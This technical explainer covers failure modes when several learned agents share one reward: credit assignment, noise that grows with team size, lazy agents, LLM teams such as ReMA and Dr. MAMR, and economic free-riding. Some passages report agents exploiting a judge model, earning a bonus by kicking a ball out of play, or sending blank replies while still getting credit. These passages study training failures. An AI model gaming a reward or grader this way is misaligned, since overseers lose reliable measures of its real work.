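# Failure modes when multiple learned agents optimise a shared reward

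## How several agents are trained on one reward

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a job together. After each attempt, a scoring rule turns the group's result into one number, the shared reward, and training adjusts every agent to raise it. Researchers have applied the method to simulated warehouse robots, units in computer games and, more recently, teams of language models that write text or code together. Some teams learn to cooperate well. Others end up with idle members, settle into a poor joint habit, work well only with the partners they trained with, or raise the score without doing the job. These failures have different causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

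### One agent and its reward

A robot learning to clear boxes out of a room observes something at each step, picks an action, and sometimes receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards from a whole attempt, often with later rewards counting for less. Nobody shows the robot the right action, so training runs the policy and makes the actions the robot took more likely if the return was good and less likely if it was bad.

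Good or bad compared with what? The usual yardstick is a baseline, typically an estimate of the return that the policy gets on average from that point. How much better an action did than the baseline is its advantage. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it exactly: the expected return after a particular action, minus the expected return averaged over all the actions the policy might take there. In its simplest form the update is

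$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, α is a small step size, G is the return and b is the baseline. The term π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after h, the history of what the agent has observed and done. The last factor is the direction of change in θ that makes a more likely. The estimated advantage, (G − b), determines how far θ moves and whether it moves in that direction or the opposite one. If b does not depend on the action, subtracting it does not change the average update and can reduce the noise.

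### Two robots, two views, one score

Now there are two robots in the room, a red one and a blue one. Most of the boxes are light, but one is heavy and takes both robots to lift. Each robot can sense only the squares around it. The team scores one point for every light box it removes and five for the heavy one.

The standard model of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, and every part has a counterpart in the room:

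- I is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- S is the set of states. A state records where every box and robot really is.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to robot i, such as moving, lifting or waiting. One action from each robot makes a joint action **a**.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that the joint action **a** turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
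- Oᵢ is the set of things robot i can observe, and O(**o**, **a**, s′) is the probability that the robots receive the observations **o** once **a** has led to s′.
- H is the number of steps in an attempt, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. Most uses need only one of the two.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) for each robot. Each robot must choose its action aᵢ using only its own history hᵢ. For example, if the blue robot is in the far corner, it must decide whether to walk over to the heavy box without knowing whether the red robot is already there.

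That restriction makes the problem very hard. Suppose each robot has only four actions and five possible observations, and an attempt lasts three steps. A robot can then face 31 different histories, which gives it 4³¹ possible policies (about 4.6 × 10¹⁸) even if it never acts at random. The pair has roughly 2 × 10³⁷ joint policies. As Amato notes, the computation needed to find the best one grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, and no known learning algorithm is guaranteed to find it under partial observation. Some methods do guarantee a local optimum, a joint policy that no small adjustment improves, so a team can finish training properly and still perform far below the best it could do.

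### Common-payoff, zero-sum and mixed-motive games

The same robots moving the same boxes would be playing a different game if their rewards changed. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent problems by how the agents' payoffs relate. In a common-payoff game, every agent has the same reward function, R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N, as when both robots receive the team's points. A Dec-POMDP is always a game of this type. In a zero-sum game, the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss, as when each robot scores its own boxes minus its rival's. Agents for zero-sum games are usually trained by self-play, in which a policy practises against copies of itself. In a mixed-motive game, individual rewards partly agree and partly conflict, as when each robot receives the team's points minus a penalty for its own battery use. Larger systems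 can combine these types, as in football, where each team has a common payoff and the game between the teams is zero-sum.

Designers often choose a shared reward because it is easy to write down. Huh and Mohapatra point out that defining a reward for each individual can be difficult where defining a single one for all is trivial. Counting the boxes outside the room, for example, is much easier than working out the blue robot's share when it held the door. But a single number carries little information. Du and colleagues observe that when one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, it is impossible to tell from the shared reward whose action earned it. Working out how much each agent contributed is the problem of credit assignment.

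### Independent learning

The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent run a single-agent method and treat its teammates as part of the environment. The update is the one given above, with separate parameters and histories for each robot but the same G:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Suppose the red robot gets a light box out in two attempts out of five, while the blue robot spins in a corner. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average return is 0.4. The advantage is 0.6 in a successful attempt and −0.4 in a failed one, and it multiplies both robots' updates. Training therefore makes the blue robot's spinning more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. Over the five attempts, two increases of 0.6 and three decreases of 0.4 cancel. This is the correct result, because spinning doesn't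 affect the reward, but the red robot's varying success adds a lot of noise to the blue robot's updates.

Because each robot picks its action separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per robot, and changing θᵢ affects only robot i's term. Amato credits Peshkin and colleagues with showing, in 2000, that separate updates of this kind add up to exactly the same update as training the whole team at once, provided all the agents learn at the same time from the same attempts. So a shared reward moves each agent in the right direction on average. The problem is the noise around that average, which tends to grow as more teammates' chance outcomes affect the same G.

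Independent learners also face non-stationarity, which means that the environment changes as they learn. For the blue robot, the red robot is part of the environment, and the red robot's policy is changing too, so what worked earlier in training may no longer work. This does the most harm to methods that store old attempts and learn from them again, because the teammates no longer behave as they did in those records.

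### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Most training happens in a simulator, where the designer can inspect everything. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this access. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark built on a war game, describes a learning algorithm that has access to every agent's history and the true state, while each finished policy can use only its own agent's history. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea to work on team decisions from the 1950s, in which a planner derives a solution for the whole team and gives each member a part. Full centralisation, with one controller choosing every agent's action, would allow tighter coordination, but it needs constant communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

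The extra information usually goes into a critic, a second network that estimates how well the team is doing and that nobody needs once training is over. Multi-agent PPO (for proximal policy optimisation) is the most widely used method of this type. It increases, for each agent,

$$\min\big(\rho_i \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)}$$

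where ρ measures how much more likely the new policy makes the action than the old one did. With ε at 0.2, the method gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round, and this keeps a lucky attempt from changing the policy too much. Independent PPO has the same formula, with a critic that knows only the agent's own history.

The advantage Â in multi-agent PPO has no agent subscript because it is computed for the whole team. It measures how much better things went than the critic predicted, and the algorithm applies the same value to every agent. A critic given the positions of all the boxes can remove some of the noise, but it still does not separate the red robot's contribution from the blue robot's.

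The benefit of centralised training depends on the task. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods on 25 common-payoff tasks. In a small simulated warehouse with four robots, which can block one another in narrow passages, multi-agent PPO reached an average return of 49.4, against 31.8 for independent PPO. With two robots in the same warehouse, the returns were nearly equal (21.2 against 20.2). Four other centralised methods scored below 1.2 in the four-robot task. Rewards in that task are rare because the robots earn nothing until they deliver a shelf, and Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that these methods' larger networks had too little signal to learn from.

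The theoretical case for central critics is also weaker than their popularity suggests. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, central and decentralised critics give the same updates on average. A central critic can also add noise, because each agent's update must average over everything its teammates might have seen and done. A critic that knows only the true state can be wrong. In a standard test problem, two agents must listen to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. Listening does not move the tiger, so a critic based only on the true state assigns no value to listening, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

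### Teams of language models

For a large language model a critic is expensive, and a cheaper method has taken over. The team makes several attempts at the same task, a scoring rule grades each, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP in which an observation is a prompt and an action is a complete response. With N attempts and returns G⁽¹⁾ to G⁽ᴺ⁾, the advantage of attempt j is

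$$\hat{A}^{(j)} = G^{(j)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} G^{(k)}$$

and it multiplies the update for every model's response in that attempt. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's returns. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the advantages are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, or plus and minus 1 after the division. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the team learns nothing from that task.

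In the coding experiment of Liu and colleagues, one model with about 3 billion parameters wrote a helper function and a second wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. On problems chosen because they can be split, the untrained pair passed 40.1% of the tests and the trained pair 71.2%. A single 7-billion-parameter model passed 63.4%, or 66.7% after training. On a general set of problems, the trained pair did slightly worse than the single model, 61.6% against 64.8%. Some of those tasks, such as finding the length of a string, leave nothing for a second programmer to do, so the pair tended to cooperate only superficially, with the main function merely wrapping the helper.

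Dividing by the group's spread creates a problem of its own when the agents have different roles. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that the typical squared size of agent k's updates scales with

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the attempts, and μₖ and σₖ are the same quantities over the steps at which agent k was active. Imagine eight attempts of which one succeeds, and a checking agent that acts seven times in the success and once in each failure. Half of its steps then belong to a success, although only an eighth of the attempts do, and the factor comes to about 3.6. Larger mismatches produce sudden jumps that can wreck a training run. The remedy in *Dr. MAS* is to normalise each agent's advantages with its own μₖ and σₖ. Average accuracy rose by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on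 multi-step search, compared with ordinary group-relative training, and the jumps largely disappeared. This steadies the size of the updates but does not assign credit: a useless message in a successful attempt still earns a positive advantage.

The method is still used on larger teams. *DecArena* (2026) applies it to groups of complete attempts by decentralised teams, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Its reward is conditional on success, to keep agents from collecting points for efficiency without finishing the task.

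### Four sources of failure

After training, the blue robot might stand still while the red one does all the work. This could happen for four different reasons.

The learning signal may have been too weak. In a pure common-payoff game, no agent gains by shirking, because if the blue robot's help would raise the team's reward, standing still lowers its own payoff by the same amount. Idleness in such a game is therefore a failure of learning, unless waiting is the right thing to do, as when the doorway is too narrow for two. A pair that ignores the heavy box because neither robot gains by trying to lift it alone has also failed to learn. Both would gain if both changed their behaviour, but training has not found that change.

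If each robot is penalised for its own battery use, the game becomes mixed-motive, and standing still may be the blue robot's best choice. A stronger learning signal would then make it stand still more reliably.

The reward can also measure the wrong thing. If the scoring rule deducts more for a collision than it adds for a box, a robot can score best by staying still. The fault is then in the reward both robots are maximising, not in the learning or in a conflict between their interests. Most rewards are proxies for the intended goal. In a writing task, Liu and colleagues scored logical coherence by counting transition words, and they describe their measures as simple approximations.

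Finally, the policy may depend on its training partners or its setting. For example, the two robots might develop a signal during training, so that the blue one waits by the heavy box until the red one has circled it twice. The blue robot performs perfectly with its old partner, but it waits forever with a new red robot that never circles, even though the new robot has the same goal. The training score doesn't reflect this failure, because training never included an unfamiliar partner.

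We can tell which of these explains why the blue robot stands still only by changing something, such as the partner, the battery charge, the scoring rule or the quality of the training signal, and seeing whether the robot moves.

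## How agents come to stop contributing

Training regularly produces agents that contribute almost nothing, even though no agent in a common-payoff game gains by idling. One reason is that each agent accounts for less of the variation in the shared reward as the team grows, so it takes more attempts to learn which of its actions help. Another is that once one agent performs well, a teammate that experiments can lower the score, and training then discourages the teammate from acting.

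### How the signal fades as the team grows

If N agents each pick 0 or 1 at random and share a reward equal to the sum of their picks, every agent should learn to pick 1. Switching from 0 to 1 raises the reward by exactly 1, whatever the other agents pick. Each of the other N − 1 picks has a variance of 1/4, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of ½√(N − 1).

Suppose the agent tries each action m times and compares the two average rewards. The true difference is 1. The standard error of the measured difference, which is its typical distance from the truth, is

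$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\cdot\frac{N-1}{4}}=\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{2m}}$$

A common rule of thumb is to treat a difference as real when it reaches two standard errors. That requires a standard error of 1/2, which gives m = 2(N − 1). The agent therefore needs two trials of each action with one teammate, and 200 of each with 100 teammates.

The policy update has the same problem. Suppose the agent picks 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), θ starts at 0, and the baseline is the average reward, N/2. The update from one attempt then averages 1/4 of the step size for any team size, but its standard deviation is ¼√(N − 1) times the step size. With two agents, every attempt either moves the agent towards picking 1 or leaves its policy unchanged. With 101 agents, the standard deviation is 2.5 times the step size, which is ten times the average update, and about 46% of attempts move the agent towards picking 0.

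All of this noise comes from teammates that are still experimenting. A teammate that picks 1 nine times out of ten has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one that picks it half the time, so the noise shrinks as teammates settle on a choice. With small enough steps, everyone in this game eventually learns to pick 1, though a big team takes much longer.

Real tasks are messier, but the noise grows in much the same way. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two updates for agent i in a team of n. One uses a critic that scores the joint action, and the other uses an ideal critic that averages out whatever the teammates do. They proved that

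$$\text{extra variance of the first} \;\le\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any agent's action can have given what the others do, Bᵢ is the largest possible size of ∇log π for agent i, and γ is the discount factor. This is a ceiling, so it allows linear growth without guaranteeing it.

Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) give a shorter argument in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*. When an agent optimises the whole team's reward, its advantage estimate is a sum of terms, one for its effect on each member's reward. If the errors in these terms are uncorrelated, their variances add, and the total grows in proportion to team size. Kapoor and colleagues call this growth roughly linear. Their upper bound also covers positively correlated errors, in which case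 the variance can grow with the square of team size.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how gradient variance grows with the number of agents. In their test game, N agents each send one unit of demand to one of N resources, and all of them share the cost of congestion. The game is simple enough that they could compute the exact gradient and measure how widely the sampled gradients scatter around it. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, which is a little faster than linear.

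Training can suffer well before teams get that big. Yang and Liu also trained dispatchers to place computing jobs on servers. With two dispatchers, multi-agent PPO and independent PPO did about as well as a method that guides each agent with an engineering model of the system. With ten, they scored −29.4 and −28.7 against −9.7 for the guided method (closer to zero is better), despite training for two and a half times as many episodes. The guided method has knowledge that the other two lack, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

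### Why a few teammates help and many do not

Teammates add noise, but a lone agent does not always learn best, because some useful actions earn nothing by themselves. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) proved one theorem about how teammates help an agent learn these supporting actions, and another about how the learning signal vanishes when there are too many teammates.

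Their basic example has two places, a switch and a reward point. Visiting the switch earns nothing, but it arms the reward point, where the next visitor collects a reward r. A lone agent always gets 0 at the switch, so it has trouble learning to go there. Now let n agents split their rewards equally. An agent at the switch gets at least r/n whenever a teammate is collecting at that moment. If each teammate is away from the reward point with probability ζ, the chance that at least one is there is

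$$1-\zeta^{\,n-1}$$

which climbs towards 1 as the team grows. With ζ at 0.5, it is 50% for one teammate and 94% for four. The first theorem generalises this: there are environments in which a larger team makes an agent more likely to receive a reward for a supporting action than it would be alone.

But the agent would get the same share while standing somewhere useless. The second theorem describes what happens as the number of agents grows. An average of n independent rewards has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one agent's reward. (The printed proof has σ²/√n, an error that doesn't change the conclusion.) As n grows, the team reward therefore approaches a constant, whatever any one agent does, and carries less information about anyone's actions. In the picking game the reward was a sum, so its variance grew, but this is only a difference of scale. Averaging also divides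 an agent's own effect by n, so the agent still needs 2(N − 1) trials of each action.

The theorem describes a limit and gives no team size at which learning breaks down. To see where that happens in practice, Radke and colleagues varied the team size in four environments:

- **4-States** adds two useless places to the switch and the reward point. A lone agent got 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair got 66.5%. Bigger teams did worse than the pair relative to their own optimum, with too many visits to the switch and too few to the reward point.
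- **Cleanup** is a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and only picking apples earns points. Teams of two and four earned the most, with half of the agents cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked the same stretch of river.
- **Neural MMO** is a large foraging world in which agents need both food and water. A lone agent earned nothing. Teams of two, three and four did best, with agents specialising in one resource or the other, and returns diminished beyond four.
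- **The iterated prisoner's dilemma** had a population of 30 agents that could pay 1 to give another agent 5. Without teams, they learned to defect. With a single teammate each, they learned to cooperate, even though they met that teammate in only 3% of encounters. With teams of 30, they acted close to randomly.

Teams of two to four did well in all of these environments. That range probably depends on how many distinct jobs these small worlds contain, which is also how Radke and colleagues explain the Neural MMO result. As teams grew, the agents' policies became more random in Cleanup and Neural MMO, and agents in 4-States and the prisoner's dilemma came to value all their actions about equally. Agents in the large teams were still active, but they had not learned which of their actions mattered.

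### How one agent's success makes another idle

An agent can also settle into doing nothing, and the shared reward can fail to correct it. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) give an example in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*. Four agents hunt two prey on a grid, and each capture takes two agents at once. When two succeed, each of the four receives 5 points, including any that wandered about in a corner. They propose rewarding an agent only if a prey was in its view just before the capture. This is a rough test, since an agent can watch a capture without helping.

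Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "lazy agent" for an agent that does not contribute, in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They first saw the problem in a centralised learner, a single system that chooses the actions of two agents. Once one agent had learned a useful policy, the other's exploration got in its way and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from learning.

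"Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" uses a two-player football team, rewarded for goals, to illustrate how an agent can stop contributing. Suppose the better player scores from 30% of its shots and the weaker player from 10%, and the weaker player can always pass to the better one, who then shoots. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. The weaker player therefore learns to shoot less often, and with less practice it remains a poor shot.

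Unlike in the picking game, more data would not help here, because the estimate is already accurate. Given the players' present skills, the weaker one should pass. But the update does not account for how good that player could become, so the team gets stuck at a local optimum. Noise can start this process by affecting which player improves first, and the better player's success then keeps it going.

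Sunehag and colleagues tested remedies in small mazes where two agents could see only a few squares around them. In a task called Fetch, the agents pick up objects at one end and carry them to the other, for 3 points per pick-up and 5 per delivery. The best plan is to alternate, with one agent returning as the other arrives. When a single narrow corridor joined the two ends, one agent became lazy even under their own method, which splits the team's estimated value into a part for each agent. The laziness went away when both agents used the same network weights, because whatever one agent learned, the other could do too, so there was no weaker agent to discourage. Agents that also received a label for their role learned the one-corridor task perfectly.

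Sharing weights has drawbacks when agents need to behave differently. In one task, an apple gave ten times as much reward when one particular agent ate it, and a network shared by both agents had trouble with the difference.

Movement is not a reliable test of laziness, because an agent can be still for a good reason or move constantly to no effect. *Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on "external states", the parts of the world outside the agents themselves, such as the ball in football. It uses a learned model of the environment to predict whether the external state would have turned out differently if the agent had acted differently. The method then gives each agent a bonus for its individual influence, and another for influence that the agents have together. It achieved the best results of its time on versions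 of a StarCraft benchmark and a football simulator in which rewards are rare.

The influence bonus rewards a player for affecting the ball, whether or not that helps the team. A player that keeps kicking the ball out of play still earns it. The bonus makes sense early in training, when goals are so rare that affecting the ball at all is progress, but only the team's reward reflects whether the player's actions were useful.

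### A language model that leaves the work to its partner

Laziness has since appeared in a team of language models called ReMA, which Wan and colleagues introduced in 2025 to solve mathematics problems. One agent, here called the planner, breaks the problem down and monitors progress. A second agent, the reasoner, carries out the steps. They take turns until the planner declares the problem finished and the reasoner gives the answer. The only reward depends on the final answer, and training applies one team-level advantage to every turn in the attempt.

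In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoner in this system often does almost nothing. In one example, the team has to count the ways of arranging the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner works out the whole solution in its first turn, but gets 2,520 instead of 1,260 because it accounts for the repeated L and not the repeated E. The reasoner sends a blank reply. The planner then declares the problem finished, and the reasoner gives 2,520 as the answer.

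The planner and the reasoner share the same weights but receive different instructions, so a single network can learn to contribute in one role and not in the other. This is surprising because sharing weights had prevented idleness in the maze. The agents also take turns, so a blank reply leaves the next turn with less to build on, and one would expect training to discourage it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each agent contributes by blocking the model's attention to one whole step at a time and recording how much the probabilities for the next step changed. A small change means the step had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell steadily towards zero, while the planner's grew. After about 150 training steps, the run collapsed and the reward dropped to zero. A smaller model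 with 3 billion parameters collapsed after only 20 steps.

They also instructed the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, and the reasoner not to give empty or trivial replies. This narrowed the gap in influence, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the untrained team scored 75.0%, the trained team 74.4% and the trained team with new instructions 75.6%. These scores differ by three to six problems, so the influence measurements are the stronger evidence.

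Prompting probably helped only partly because an instruction can rule out a blank reply but doesn't change the reward or how training spreads it over the turns. The reasoner can follow the instruction by restating what the planner has just written, and if the answer is right, the restatement earns as much credit as real work would.

### Does dividing by the number of turns cause the laziness?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the training formula. So that long conversations don't dominate, ReMA divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. The gradient from turn t of an attempt τ is

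$$g_t(\tau)=\frac{1}{T(\tau)}\,Z_t(\tau)$$

where T is the number of turns and Z is what the turn would contribute without the division. Now take two attempts that begin identically and earn the same final reward, one with T_S turns and a longer one with T_L. The theorem is that the shorter attempt has the larger gradient at that turn unless Z is at least T_L/T_S times as large in the longer one. For example, if a two-turn and a six-turn attempt both succeed with an advantage of 0.5, each turn of the short one gets a weight of 0.25 and each turn of the long one gets 0.083. The quickest route to a right answer is for the planner to solve the problem alone and the reasoner to copy the result. In the first 20 steps of training, the attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than the others.

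However, the theorem doesn't fully support this account. Zhang and colleagues write that the bias also holds for failed attempts, because training penalises the shorter one less. Their formula implies the opposite, since the shorter failure has the larger gradient and training therefore discourages it more. The advantages within a group of attempts sum to zero, so if short and long attempts succeed equally often, the extra reinforcement of short successes and the extra penalty on short failures cancel on average. Dividing by the number of turns therefore favours short conversations only when they succeed more often than the group as a whole. That may well be common on problems the planner can solve alone, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

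Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by scoring each turn separately, with a second model judging its quality, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They suspect that the agents had learned to exploit the judge.

### The repaired team

Their own repair, called Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- **No division by turns.** Every turn counts fully, however long the conversation is.
- **A bonus for influence.** The method compares the probability of the next step with and without the current one in the history. A single comparison depends heavily on wording, so it averages over steps with nearly the same meaning from other attempts.
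- **Restarts.** The reasoner can discard its earlier replies and begin again. To score a restart, the method hides those replies and checks whether the final answer becomes more likely. If it does, the restart earns +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the answer becomes less likely, the signs are reversed.

The advantage for each step is then

$$A^{\text{step}}=\tilde A+0.1\,\tilde C+0.1\,\tilde R$$

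where Ã comes from the final answer, C̃ from the influence of the step and R̃ from the restart score, all put on a common scale. As printed, the formula for influence subtracts in the order that gives an influential step a low score, so the sign presumably flips somewhere in the implementation.

With these changes, both agents' influence grew during training, and the runs no longer collapsed. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over seven mathematics benchmarks. All the systems start from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

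| Model size | Single agent, trained | Team, prompted only | ReMA, trained | Dr. MAMR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.70 | 30.63 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 55.08 | 50.24 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 58.05 | 55.41 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

ReMA's training raised the team's average score at every model size even as one agent stopped contributing, so the team's score alone would have hidden the problem. The problem is visible in the comparison with a single agent, which outperformed the original team at every size. The repaired team outperformed the single agent at every size, mainly on harder problems, though at 14 billion parameters the single agent still had a slight lead on the two easiest benchmarks.

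Zhang and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time from the 7-billion-parameter team and tested it on four of the benchmarks. The team with all the changes averages 50.0%, the single agent 46.2% and ReMA 41.0%. Restoring the division by turns lowers the team's average to 45.0%, and removing the influence bonus instead lowers it to 43.6%. Taking out the division therefore helps, but without the influence bonus the team still scores below the single agent.

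Without restarts, the team averages 47.2%, about one point above the single agent. Only the full version has a clear lead, and some of that lead may come from extra training. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on worked examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart. Some tests are also very small. AIME24 has 30 problems, of which the full version solved six, while the version without the influence bonus and the version with the division restored each solved four.

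## Free-riding when effort has a private cost

None of the idle agents in the previous section gained anything by idling. An agent can gain by idling when its effort lowers only its own payoff but benefits the whole team. Economists call this idleness free-riding. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) gives the standard account of it for teams in which nobody can observe how hard each member works.

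### Why ten workers each do a tenth of the work

Suppose N workers each choose an effort e. The team's output is the sum of their efforts, they split it equally, and effort e costs the worker e²/2. Worker i's payoff is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e_j - \frac{e_i^2}{2}$$

Worker i receives 1/N of the output from any extra effort but bears all of its marginal cost, eᵢ. The worker therefore chooses eᵢ = 1/N, whatever the others do. The group receives all of the extra output, so it does best when everyone chooses an effort of 1.

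With ten workers, each chooses an effort of 0.1. Output is 1 and the efforts cost 0.05 in total, which leaves 0.95, or 0.095 per worker. If everyone chose 1, output would be 10 and the cost would be 5, which would leave 5, or 0.5 per worker. But a worker who cut back alone from 1 to 0.1 would lose only 0.09 in pay and save 0.495 in effort costs. Under the equal split, hiring more people barely raises output net of costs, which is 1 − 1/(2N) for N workers. Going from ten workers to a hundred raises it from 0.95 to 0.995, whereas with full effort it would rise from 5 to 50.

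Splitting the output differently doesn't solve the problem either. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof of Holmström's theorem that no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium if the payments always add up to the output. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own choice. If ten workers all choose 1, for example, any of them could cut back to 0.9, which would save 0.095 in effort cost and reduce output by 0.1. To deter this, a worker's pay must fall by at least 0.095 when output falls to 9.9. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the pay of all ten must fall by that much, or 0.95 altogether. But total pay falls by only 0.1, so at least one worker loses less than 0.095 in pay and gains by slacking.

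Free-riding can be prevented by letting total payments differ from total output. In Border's example, each worker gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. A bonus of 0.75 would cover the effort cost of 0.5, and the ten bonuses would use 7.5 of the 10 units produced. Any worker who slacked would lose the whole bonus. However, if the other nine do nothing, no sensible effort by the tenth can reach the target, so nobody working is also an equilibrium.

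Paying every worker the whole output avoids this second equilibrium. Worker i's payoff becomes Σeⱼ − eᵢ²/2, and the best effort is 1 whatever the others do. But ten workers who produce 10 would have to receive 100. Holmström argued that this gives an outside owner a role in running a scheme in which payments don't add up to the output. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that such schemes are only sure to work when the workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return, so this limit matters less for trained agents.

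A designer can give ten agents a reward of 10 each without spending anything, because a training reward isn't money. A shared reward gives every agent the same full amount, which is why free-riding disappears in a common-payoff game.

### How private costs come back

A designer can bring the problem back by charging agents for the resources they use. The team reward in *s³* (2026), a method for training groups of language models, avoids this by charging for tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates, at the level of the team:

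$$R = S\left(1-\lambda\min\left(1,\frac{\sum_i|\tau_i|}{NL}\right)\right)$$

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, |τᵢ| is the number of tokens agent i generates, L is each agent's token allowance, and λ is 0.25. A team that succeeds using half its combined allowance scores 0.875. A failed team is not penalised for the tokens it used, because a penalty would reward giving up early.

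In a team of ten, an agent that uses its whole allowance lowers the reward for success by 0.025. If its work raises the team's chance of success from 80% to 90%, the work is worth doing under this team charge. But if the designer instead deducted 0.25 from each agent's own reward for success when it used up its allowance, the same work would lower the agent's expected reward from 0.8 to 0.675, and the agent would learn to save its tokens. An individual charge of 0.025 would avoid this problem, as long as one agent's messages don't make the others write more. Free-riding is a risk when an agent's private cost is too large relative to its credit for the team's result.

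Individual bonuses have the same effect, because an agent may have to give up its bonus to help a teammate. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a text game. An agent can earn 0.35 points by answering an easy question of its own, or pay a fee to uncover a danger in its partner's task and post a warning. In one version, a scripted partner always uses the warning, and the team's success is worth 1 point, which the two agents share. Helping therefore earns the agent more only if its share is more than 0.35 plus the fee, or more than 45% of the point when the fee is 0.10.

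Across nine fees, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched from not helping to helping very near the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping lowered its own score, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus helped in 46.3% of such decisions, so it did not always maximise its own score even though it switched close to the predicted share.

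Fable's generosity also depended on the set-up. In a version with no scripted partner, it got the information 55.6% of the time when it was free and only 5.6% of the time when the fee was 0.15. Nobody had trained these models on the game's payoffs, so at least some current models respond to a private cost when their instructions simply state one.

Separately owned agents are the hardest case because no single designer sets their rewards. If two firms' robots share a warehouse, each firm pays for its own batteries and earns from its own deliveries, so when one firm's robot clears a blocked aisle, that firm bears the whole cost of work that helps both.

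### Cleaning the river

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studied how agents learn in such a situation. It used Cleanup, the river-cleaning game that Radke and colleagues later used for their teams. Each of the five agents earns 1 point for every apple it eats and nothing for cleaning. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river. Each attempt starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so at least one agent has to clean before any can eat. An agent can also fine another, which deducts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the target's.

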